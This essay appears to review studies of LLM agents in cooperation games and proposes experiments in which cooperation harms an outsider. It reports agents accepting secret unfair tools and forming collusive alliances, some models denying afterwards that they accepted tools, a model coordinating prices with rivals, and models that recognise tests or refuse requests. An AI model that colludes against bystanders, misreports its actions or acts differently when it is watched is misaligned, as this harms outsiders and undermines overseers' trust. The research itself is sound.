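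In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each player earns that price. If they differ, the player with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Both do well at $5, but each gains by going a dollar lower, and that reasoning leads them down to $2. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the same kind of game and describes the players as competing sellers, so cooperation means keeping prices high. If each seller had one customer, moving from $2 to $5 would earn the sellers $6 more in total and cost the customers $6 more. The game leaves out customers, so the high price counts as the best result.

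Public goods tests have the same limit. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and tokens in the common fund grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared them equally. Agents could also join a version of the group in which members paid to reward or punish each other. The last column shows how often agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

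| Model | Average contribution | Free riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3. The models in the bottom five rows were trained to reason before answering, and they contributed the least. These models are now old, and in CoopEval's one-shot games reasoning models no longer differ from the others, since both kinds defect.

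Each contributed token raises the group's total by 0.6. If each contribution also took one token from a bystander, the combined total for the group and the bystander would fall by 0.4. The Llama agents, which look best in the table, would then do the most damage, and the o1-mini agents the least.

### Some agents cooperate when it helps nobody

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) raises a different doubt about cooperation scores. Six players each started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining savings with probability p. Contributions were not refunded in either case. The best plan for the group is to contribute nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 when p is above one half.

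The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.20, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Four of them contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although a group that meets the target then gives up half of its 240 units for no benefit. Several models correctly calculated which plan would earn more at a given risk, but contributed about the same amount anyway.

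Different instructions may explain why these results seem to contradict CoopEval's. The standard prompt here gave the models no personal goal, said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Removing the hints or the moral wording changed little, but most models contributed less at zero risk when the prompt stated that only their own final payoff mattered.

Concern for others can't explain a contribution that benefits nobody. An agent that contributes out of habit would probably keep contributing even if doing so hurt an outsider. It would then look like a coalitional cooperator, though it had never weighed anyone's payoff. The prompt calls the pool a "climate account", but the catastrophe can hurt only the six players.

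### What will an agent give up for a partner?

A better measure of concern for others holds the agent's own cost fixed and varies what others gain. *Coopshift* (2026) does this with a three-player game. A cooperator pays a cost c, and the other two players together gain R times c, where R is 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 or 2.4. If a is the weight an agent puts on the others' payoffs, it cooperates in a single round when a is above 1/R. This threshold falls from 0.91 at the lowest R to 0.42 at the highest, so an agent's weight on its partners can be inferred from the value of R at which it starts to cooperate. Cooperation makes the group richer at every value of R, and nobody outside the group loses anything.

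In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether agents would sacrifice reward to keep a teammate safe. An agent could take a reward of 0.35 for itself, or give it up and bear a further cost to look up a danger that threatened its teammate. Looking it up earned the pair a prize of 1, split in fixed shares. With a cost of 0.10, a selfish agent should look up the danger only if its share of the prize is above 0.45.

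OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like that selfish agent. Its switching points were within 0.013 of the prediction on average, and it never looked up the danger when doing so would have left it 0.05 worse off overall. With a share of 0.40, looking it up would have given the teammate at least 0.60, so an agent that valued its teammate's payoff at more than about 0.08 times its own would have done so.

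With a scripted teammate, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 looked up the danger in 97.9% of the cases where this lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and some of their explanations mentioned protecting the teammate. Fable cooperated much less when its teammate was another agent and the full game included warnings and later decisions. In that game, it looked up the danger only 5.6% of the time when this deducted 0.15 from its payoff, although both agents would have gained if both had done so.

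Even consistent generosity would not show whether an agent is a welfarist or a coalitional cooperator, because both would protect a teammate when doing so harms nobody else.

### Two definitions of collusion

Researchers who study cooperation that hurts somebody have to decide when it counts as collusion. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, use a definition that Jack Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023. It compares a baseline way of playing a game with an alternative. The alternative is weakly collusive if at least two players, the colluders, each expect to earn more than in the baseline, and at least one other player, the victim, expects to earn less. The colluders' intentions don't matter. Strong collusion also requires both ways of playing to be Nash equilibria, meaning no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

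In the gift game, if both players give, each gains $2 and the outsider loses h dollars for each gift. Mutual giving is therefore weakly collusive whenever h is above zero. In a single round it isn't strongly collusive, because each player would do better by keeping the money. The definition depends only on payoffs, so a victim can be someone who makes no moves.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define a coalition of two or more agents as collusive if its choices lower the team's intended objective by at least a chosen amount, compared with what the team achieves when nobody colludes. That objective could be the total payoff of everyone affected.

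| Situation | Collusive for Foxabbott and colleagues | Collusive for Nakamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both players give, and each gift costs the outsider $1 | Yes | No, the total rises by $2 |
| Both players give, and each gift costs the outsider $4 | Yes | Yes, the total falls by $4 |
| Two agents sabotage the task and lose by it themselves | No | Yes |

A welfarist who cooperates because the total rises is colluding under the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues. Under the team definition, whether this is collusion depends on whose payoffs the designer included in the objective. If the objective left out the outsider, mutual giving would never be collusive, however much harm it did.

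### A private channel inside a team

Nakamura and colleagues gave teams of agents tasks such as assigning software repairs, scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. All the agents had the same official goal. In the control condition, they talked on one public channel. In the test condition, two of them also had a private channel, but were not told to use it against the others.

The main measure, coalition advantage, is based on regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If average regret is 1 point for the two agents with the channel and 3 points for their teammates, the coalition advantage is 2. Another language model read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

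| Change compared with the public channel only | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence for Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel. If the channel made no difference, about half of the models would still show a rise by luck. In that case, 11 or more would do so about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. These counts don't measure how large each change was, but they support the effect of the instruction much better than the effect of the channel alone.

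A rise in advantage can also have an innocent cause. In one private conversation between two agents that had not been told to collude, one suggests that they take different tasks to avoid duplicating work. Extra communication often helps agents coordinate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate this effect from the effect of secrecy.

In the hospital task, a coalition could favour itself without making the whole team worse off. When the coalition included the agent who controlled shared supplies and was told to maximise its own reward, it usually gained an advantage over its teammates. The team's overall regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as without collusion. The coalition would therefore barely be detected under the team definition.

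### Accepting an unfair alliance

Zeng and Rudzicz asked whether an agent would join an alliance after learning it was unfair. They used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, make claims about them and decide whether to challenge the previous player. In Cleanup, players collect apples and can freeze each other for a few turns. The apples stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river.

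One agent was offered a secret tool, either a private message channel or strategic hints. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

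Zeng and Rudzicz then offered the same tools in neutral words, without calling them unfair. They also tested four newer models. The table shows how often each model accepted the tools.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral words | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
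| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The tools were the same, so the wording mattered. Agents may have judged the offer by the word "unfair" without working out what the tool would do to others. But the neutral offer still mentioned private, exclusive access, so an agent that thought about it could have seen the problem.

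In one control, the tools were fair and available to every player. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them, so it did distinguish fair from unfair offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused even the fair tools, so unfairness alone can't explain its refusals. In another control, the prompt no longer told agents to maximise their points and survival. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel, and the open-weight models didn't change. Obedience to the stated goal therefore explains some of the acceptance, but much of it must have another cause.

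The effects on scores come from comparing the same games played with and without tools by four small open-weight models. In Liar's Bar, agents with the channel challenged other players far less often, and 73.7% of their messages contained agreements not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game, while the other players' average fell from 3.9 to 3.1. Total points rose because the colluders gained much more than the others lost.

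The losses were much larger in Cleanup, where players outside the alliance went from 5.5 apples a game to 0.3 when the channel was added. The colluders' own average also fell slightly, from 6.8 to 5.9, though the change wasn't statistically significant. By these figures alone, the colluders didn't gain, so the alliance doesn't meet the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that it does, because the colluders' scores over the whole run were higher than in the game without tools. They may be right, but the alliance seems to have harmed outsiders more than it helped its members.

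The hints also told agents to protect their partner, so how the agents played with hints partly reflects their willingness to follow advice. The private messages are better evidence because the agents wrote the agreements themselves.

Accepting a secret tool also differs from cooperating at an outsider's expense because the other players don't know about the alliance and think everyone is following the announced rules. An agent might refuse because it dislikes cheating, even if it doesn't care about the other players' payoffs. Some models later denied having accepted a tool, mostly when the person asking couldn't check, so researchers need system records to know what an agent did.

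### Who loses when agents bid less?

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed resource, such as network capacity. Each agent paid its bid to a market operator and received a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids.

| | Each bids 0.5 | Each bids 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each agent's share | 1 | 1 |
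| Each agent's payoff | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Operator receives | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total, including the operator | 2 | 2 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5. The agents learned to bid less and came close to the outcome that was best for the two of them. The 0.8 that they gain between them by bidding less comes entirely out of what the operator receives.

This harms someone if the operator is a company that relies on the bids for income or a public body that uses them to maintain the network, but not if the payments exist only to share out capacity and the operator has no use for the money. Yao and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of the agents' payoffs, which leaves out the operator in both cases. Simulations of price fixing have the same gap if they count sellers' profits and ignore what buyers pay.

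Harm to outsiders is more plausible in their other game. Two agents choose quantities, and each pays a price per unit equal to the total quantity. The agents are described as firms, but their payoffs are those of buyers who raise the price by buying more. Each unit is worth 15 to them. When each buys 5 units, the price is 10 and each earns 25. When both cut back to 3.75 units, the price falls to 7.5 and each earns about 28.1.

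The agents gain about 6.3 in total. The game has no seller, but if it had one whose cost for each extra unit matched the price at that quantity, the seller's profit would fall from 50 to about 28.1, a loss more than three times the buyers' gain. Cooperation would then be net-harmful, as in the textbook case of a buyers' cartel.

Yao and colleagues also estimated the weight the agents seemed to give each other's payoffs (a in the gift game). In the quantity game, the estimated weight rose from 0 to 1 over five rounds as the agents matched each other's concessions. In another run, it fell to 0.6 near the end and to 0 in the last round. An agent that cared about its partner's payoff would still care in the last round, so the pattern looks more like a strategy for earning future cooperation.

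The agents also didn't discover low bidding on their own. The prompt for the bidding game explained that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, named a "low-bid cooperation state" as the goal and suggested punishing anyone who exploited it. When told to maximize profit in the current round only, the agents moved to the Nash equilibrium. The cooperative result therefore shows that agents can carry out such a plan, but not that they would choose one.

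### No test has a harmed bystander

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have had LLM agents play a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game in which cooperation harms a passive outsider. The studies above come close, but the best-known tests include no such outsider. The literature is growing fast, so an example may have gone unnoticed.

| Study | Who may lose | Can they act? | What the comparison changes |
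|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Teammates | Yes | Whether two agents can talk privately |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Rival players | Yes, but they don't know about the alliance | Whether a tool is available, or how the offer describes it |
| Yao and colleagues | Possibly the operator or seller | No | What the prompt says about cooperation and future rounds |

An agent has other reasons to act against a rival who can win or fight back. In the experiments with people, Weisel and Zultan found that it was a threat from the other group that raised cooperation. An agent that joins an alliance in Liar's Bar may be defending itself against players who want to eliminate it, a motive it would not have against a bystander.

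The comparisons also lack a baseline game in which the players' payoffs are the same but no one else is harmed. When Zeng and Rudzicz remove the secret tool, the colluders lose their advantage and the victims are spared, so a difference between the two games can't show whether agents were responding to the harm. Their neutral offer changes only the wording and keeps both the payoffs and the harm fixed. The missing experiment would keep the payoffs and the neutral wording fixed and vary only the harm.

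Without that experiment, we can't tell from a high cooperation score how an agent treats people outside the game. The Llama agents that contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens might have stopped if contributing had harmed a bystander, or they might have continued. If cooperating did harm a bystander, a low score would be as ambiguous as it is for people in Delaney and Jacobson's game.

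## How could an outsider's payoff be added to tests of AI agents?

Experiments with people already include most of what such a test needs, and the protocol proposed below builds on them. An agent plays the same simple dilemma many times, and the experimenter changes only how the players' choices affect an outsider.

### Step 1: Write the games

Two insiders and an outsider each start with $10. Each insider can pay $3 to give the other insider $5, as in the gift game, and the outsider makes no choices. There are six versions.

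| Game | What happens to the outsider | Effect of one gift on the total |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Keeps $10 | +$2 |
| Small harm | Loses $1 for each gift | +$1 |
| Large harm | Loses $4 for each gift | −$2 |
| Benefit | Gains $2 for each gift | +$4 |
| Mirror | Loses $4 each time an insider keeps the $3 | +$6 |
| Empty gift | Keeps $10, and the insider's $3 goes to nobody | −$3 |

The insiders face the same payoffs in the first five games. If the harmful game also paid them more, as a harsher cartel would, nobody could tell whether an agent was responding to the reward or the harm. This is a risk because Gächter and colleagues' most consistent finding, across three experiments with 1,993 people, was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much better than mutual defection.

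AI agents can also react to the size of the numbers used for payoffs. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by ten constants between 0.01 and 1,000. In theory this should not affect play, any more than counting in cents instead of dollars would. But cooperation shifted substantially in the five commercial models they tested, often in opposite directions. Repeating all six games with every amount multiplied by ten would show whether an agent responds to the outsider's loss or just to the number 4.

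The benefit game can reveal concern for others too weak to show up in the no-effect game or the two harmful ones. An agent that values a dollar for anyone else at 50 cents won't pay $3 to give a partner $5, because it values that gift at only $2.50. If the gift also brings the outsider $2, the agent values it at $3.50 and gives.

In the mirror game, defecting harms the outsider. An agent that prefers whichever option looks cooperative gives in both the large-harm game and the mirror game. An agent that avoids acting in any game where somebody might lose money keeps its $3 in both. An agent that cares about the outsider keeps its $3 in the large-harm game and gives in the mirror game.

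An agent might give in the mirror game out of loyalty to its partner or out of a habit of giving, so the empty gift is needed to tell the two apart. An agent that pays $3 when the money reaches nobody can't be acting out of loyalty. Most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested did something similar, paying into a fund even when it could not help anyone.

These are the choices that each type of player would make.

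| Player | No effect | Small harm | Large harm | Benefit | Mirror | Empty gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Coalitional | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives | Keeps |
| Gives out of habit | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| Welfarist | Gives | Gives | Keeps | Gives | Gives | Keeps |
| Strongly harm-averse | Gives | Keeps | Keeps | Gives | Gives | Keeps |
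| Backs away if a loss is possible | Gives | Keeps | Keeps | Gives | Keeps | Keeps |
| Gains from outsiders' losses | Keeps | Gives | Gives | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

Outsiders can be added to group games in the same way. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), three agents each decide whether to put 10 units into a fund, which is multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally. If the factor is 2, each contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by about 3.3 units and raises the other two agents' combined payoff by about 13.3, so the group gains 10. Cooperation would be net-beneficial if an outsider lost 5 units per contribution and net-harmful if the outsider lost 15.

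### Step 2: Rule out other reasons for the same choice

A selfish agent may cooperate to earn favours later, so each game should be one-shot, with a partner who never learns what the agent chose. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time with shuffled partners. Most of the language models cooperated about as often with shuffled partners as with a fixed one, or more often, so experimenters can't assume that an agent takes into account what the instructions say about its partner.

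A second run in which future partners will see the choice would check this. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) made this comparison in a simulated world where agents earn credits to pay for their own upkeep. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued its partner's credits more when its choices were public, so some of its generosity looks like an attempt to build a reputation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued its partner's credits almost the same in both cases.

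An agent may keep its money in the harmful games because it expects its partner to do the same, which would look like concern for the outsider. To check for this, the experimenter can tell the agent what its partner has already chosen, or use the strategy method, which asks for one choice if the partner gives and another if the partner doesn't.

A third option is to ask the agent what it expects. *Social Priors* (2026) did this with prosocially and antisocially trained models in a trust game, where a player sends money that triples on the way and the receiver may return some. After ten exchanges in which a user of an AI assistant had returned money, the two kinds of model expected nearly the same amount back ($15.2 and $14.9), but the prosocial models sent about $8.6 and the antisocial ones $3.7, a gap that expectations can't explain. Testers should put the question to a separate copy of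 the agent, as Huynh and colleagues did in their experiments, so that answering it can't influence the move.

Each gift should harm the outsider separately, so that withholding one reduces the harm. In the main Bonn game, an insider whose partner cooperated couldn't protect the outsider.

The agent may misunderstand the payoffs, so a separate copy of it should work out what all three parties earn for every combination of choices. If the copy can't, the agent's moves are weak evidence of its concern for anyone. Translations also need checking. In Han and colleagues' Arabic and Chinese prompts, the outcomes were penalties, but the stated goal was to maximise a reward.

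The options should be called A and B, and each letter should mean "give" half the time. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that reversing the order of the answers made models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality unreliable. The rest of the prompt also needs several versions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reworded the instruction to be selfish in some prompts, using "self-interested", "individualistic" and "opportunistic" instead, so that their results wouldn't depend on a single word.

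The main versions should avoid words like "unfair" and "victim", because several models refused a secret tool when it was called unfair but accepted the same tool when it was described in neutral words. They should also leave out any instruction to maximise earnings, which would turn the experiment into a test of obedience.

An agent that recognises a test may protect the outsider because it guesses that the tester wants this. Perrault and Wilder counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test or simulation. In the ordinary condition, GLM 5.3 did so in 19% of responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, GLM mentioned it in only 46% of responses, so a model may know it is being tested without mentioning it.

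Han and colleagues counted a reply as defection if their software couldn't interpret it after three attempts. That was a cautious rule for their purposes because it couldn't inflate the cooperation rate. In a game where cooperation harms an outsider, however, the same rule would make a confused agent look as if it were protecting the outsider. Refusals raise the same problem and can be common. In one of Perrault and Wilder's conditions, Fable declined to answer 43 of 48 requests. Tests should report both kinds of reply separately from cooperation and defection.

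Nobody can pay a language model, and Perrault and Wilder point out that it isn't clear what models want. But the outsider could be a real person or charity. The experimenter could draw one play at random, pay the outsider according to its result, and tell the agent about this in advance. This would be true, though the agent might not believe it.

### Step 3: Score the choices

Suppose two agents play the first three games 100 times each and give this often.

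| | No effect | Small harm | Large harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 80 | 78 | 75 |
| Second agent | 80 | 70 | 20 |

If an agent gives with probability p, the standard error of its measured rate over n independent plays is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 80% over 100 plays, this is 4 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 6 points. The next table shows how far each agent's rate fell from its rate in the no-effect game, with a 95% margin of error. Negative numbers are rises.

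| | Drop with small harm | Drop with large harm |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 2 points (−9 to 13) | 5 points (−7 to 17) |
| Second agent | 10 points (−2 to 22) | 60 points (49 to 71) |

The second agent clearly gives less when the harm is large. Its response to small harm is uncertain, and reliably detecting a true drop of 10 points would take about 290 plays per game. The response to small harm matters because a strongly harm-averse agent would give less, while a welfarist wouldn't change what it gives.

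The first agent may be responding to the outsider, since its giving could fall by as much as 17 points when the harm is large. With 1,000 plays per game and the same percentages, the range for that drop would narrow to between 1 and 9 points, which would show that the agent responds slightly. It gives 75% of the time when each gift makes the three parties $2 poorer, so it doesn't behave like a welfarist. How often it gives the empty gift would help show whether it is loyal to its partner or just in the habit of giving.

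The scores can also give a rough estimate of the weights. Perrault and Wilder looked for the exchange rate at which a model accepted an offer half the time. If we draw a straight line between the second agent's scores in the two harmful games, we can estimate that the agent would give half the time when each gift costs the outsider about $2.20. A welfarist would switch at $2. But a switching point of $2.20 fits both an agent that values its partner's money fully and the outsider's at 0.9, and one that uses weights of 0.8 and 0.45. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to measure the weight on the partner separately, with no outsider involved.

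All of these margins assume 100 independent plays. If the question is how the agent behaves in general, 100 answers to the same prompt don't meet that condition, because they measure only how the agent responds to that prompt. In the extreme case, if the software always picked the model's most likely answer, the agent would give the same reply 100 times and the formula would return a standard error of zero.

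Suppose an agent gives 80% of the time on average over all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between wordings. The uncertainty in an estimate of that average depends on how the experimenter divides the 100 plays among wordings.

| 100 plays divided into | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 plays | 15 points |
| 10 wordings, 10 plays each | 6 points |
| 100 wordings, 1 play each | 4 points |

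Using the same wordings in every game also helps, because if a wording makes an agent more generous in all of them, that effect cancels out when the games are compared. For a similar reason, Han and colleagues treated their five languages as five different prompts rather than translations of one prompt.

### Step 4: Change the partner

Many tests have a model play against copies of itself. Huynh and colleagues warn that an agent that adapts to its partners and an agent that follows a fixed rule can look identical in such games.

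Playing a copy can also lead even a selfish agent to give. If the agent thinks its copy will choose as it does, it expects that either both will give or both will keep, and it is $2 better off if both give. It would then give in every game except the empty gift, as a coalitional cooperator would. Telling the agent what its partner has already chosen, or pairing it with a simple script or a different model, removes most of this reasoning.

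How a test describes the partner can affect an agent's choice even when the facts don't change. Perrault and Wilder told GPT-5.6 Sol that the other agent, which had the same context up to that point, was either its "continuation" or its "fork". Sol often let itself be shut down so that a continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Tests should describe the outsider just as carefully, because Fable became more willing to let another agent shut down if that agent spent its spare credits on video games.

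After the one-shot tests, the experimenter can put different models together in repeated group games, because results from copies of one model may not carry over to mixed groups. In the mixed groups of Huynh and colleagues, one agent that stopped paying in the last round often made an otherwise successful group fail. Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied whichever agents earned the most, and in larger groups selfish strategies took over and the players ended up poorer. That study counted only the players' earnings. If cooperation did large harm to an outsider, the same shift to selfish strategies would raise the combined earnings of the players and the outsider, so a mixed-group test needs to record the outsider's earnings too.

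### What choices can't tell you about motives

An agent that behaves like the second one above and also passes the mirror and empty-gift games could be weighing everyone's payoffs, following a learned rule against costly harm to third parties, or guessing what a good assistant would do, and its choices would be the same in each case.

Average cooperation rates can hide differences in how individuals behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people in a networked prisoner's dilemma. The best-matching model came close to the human pattern of cooperation over time, but its agents differed much less from one another than people did, and they responded differently to what their neighbours had done.

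Perrault and Wilder suggest changing something that should matter under one motive but not under another. For example, the fork and the continuation are equally useful to Sol, so usefulness can't explain why it treated them differently. If Sol had treated them alike, its motive would have been unclear, because it might have valued both for their own sake or for what they could do.

An agent's written reasoning is a useful but incomplete second source of evidence. When GLM 5.3 cooperated more in public, most of the change came in responses that mentioned reputation or reciprocity. Researchers can see only summaries of Sol's and Fable's reasoning, and Sol's summaries often left out the reason for a shift in its behaviour.

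Researchers could also look inside the model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activity that changed how much it gave away in a dictator game. Pushing the model along that direction also raised its giving in public goods and trust games, while its answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed. Researchers could apply the same push in the large-harm game. If the model then gave more, the direction would represent something closer to generosity towards a partner than concern for everyone.

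### Step 5: Check the scores against a later task

A game score is useful to somebody deploying agents only if it predicts how the agents behave outside the game. Researchers could test this by running the same models on a later task, unlike the game, in which they could gain at an outsider's expense. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

In the closest study, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six economic games, then put the same models in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Behaviour in the games predicted the quality of the reports, even after controlling for model size and scores on ability tests.

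More cooperative models wrote better reports on some measures and worse reports on others. Models that put more effort into a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Models that gave more to their group in a public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, though of higher quality by another measure. Researchers designing a test with outsiders would therefore have to specify in advance which choice should predict which behaviour.

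The evidence is also limited because the analysis uses 3,473 observations but only 41 different sets of game scores, since each model's scores are the same in all of its observations. The equation includes five measures of size and ability as well, and as published it has no term for other differences between models. This is the same problem as with repeated samples. Good teamwork also doesn't imply restraint towards outsiders, since a team that works well together may do them more damage.

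Other results on transfer between games are mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences separately in several games and found that estimates from one game often matched those from another. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that those that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when bargaining. Asking models about themselves isn't a reliable substitute for these tests. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered personality questionnaires coherently, but their answers didn't predict their choices.

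The secret tools that Zeng and Rudzicz offered could serve as the later task, but most of the models they tested accepted nearly every time, which leaves little variation to predict. The experimenter would also have to score whether a model accepts, not whether an alliance forms, because an alliance also depends on the model it invites. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints every time, but only 3% of its offers led to an alliance because the other 97% went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused.

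Price setting is a better candidate because customers really are bystanders. Agents have already coordinated prices in tests. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a business simulation called Vending-Bench, and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". However, every model would have to be tested in the same market, because the number of agents can affect how much prices rise. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that valued future profits raised prices by 36%, but five such agents raised them by only 3%.

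The task also needs a harmless version, in which the same sellers could gain just as much by coordinating something that costs customers nothing, such as delivery routes. Without it, a model that is bad at coordinating would look considerate. The prediction to test is that, among models that give equally often in the no-effect game, those that stop giving when the harm is large will agree to fewer price increases but coordinate deliveries as often as the rest.

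It is hard to find enough models to test whether game scores predict later conduct. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Models from one company also tend to behave alike, so thirty models from five companies may be closer to five independent cases than to thirty. In the comparison of 25 models, the four leading Anthropic models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models between 1.5% and 6.3%.

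Experimenters could avoid this limit by training two copies of the same model, one to protect the outsider in the gift game and the other to ignore the outsider, and then giving both the pricing task. If the first copy agreed to fewer price increases than the second, the game and the task would share something that training can change. If both copies behaved the same way, the training would have taught them only how to play the gift game, and a model's score in that game would not predict how it treats customers.
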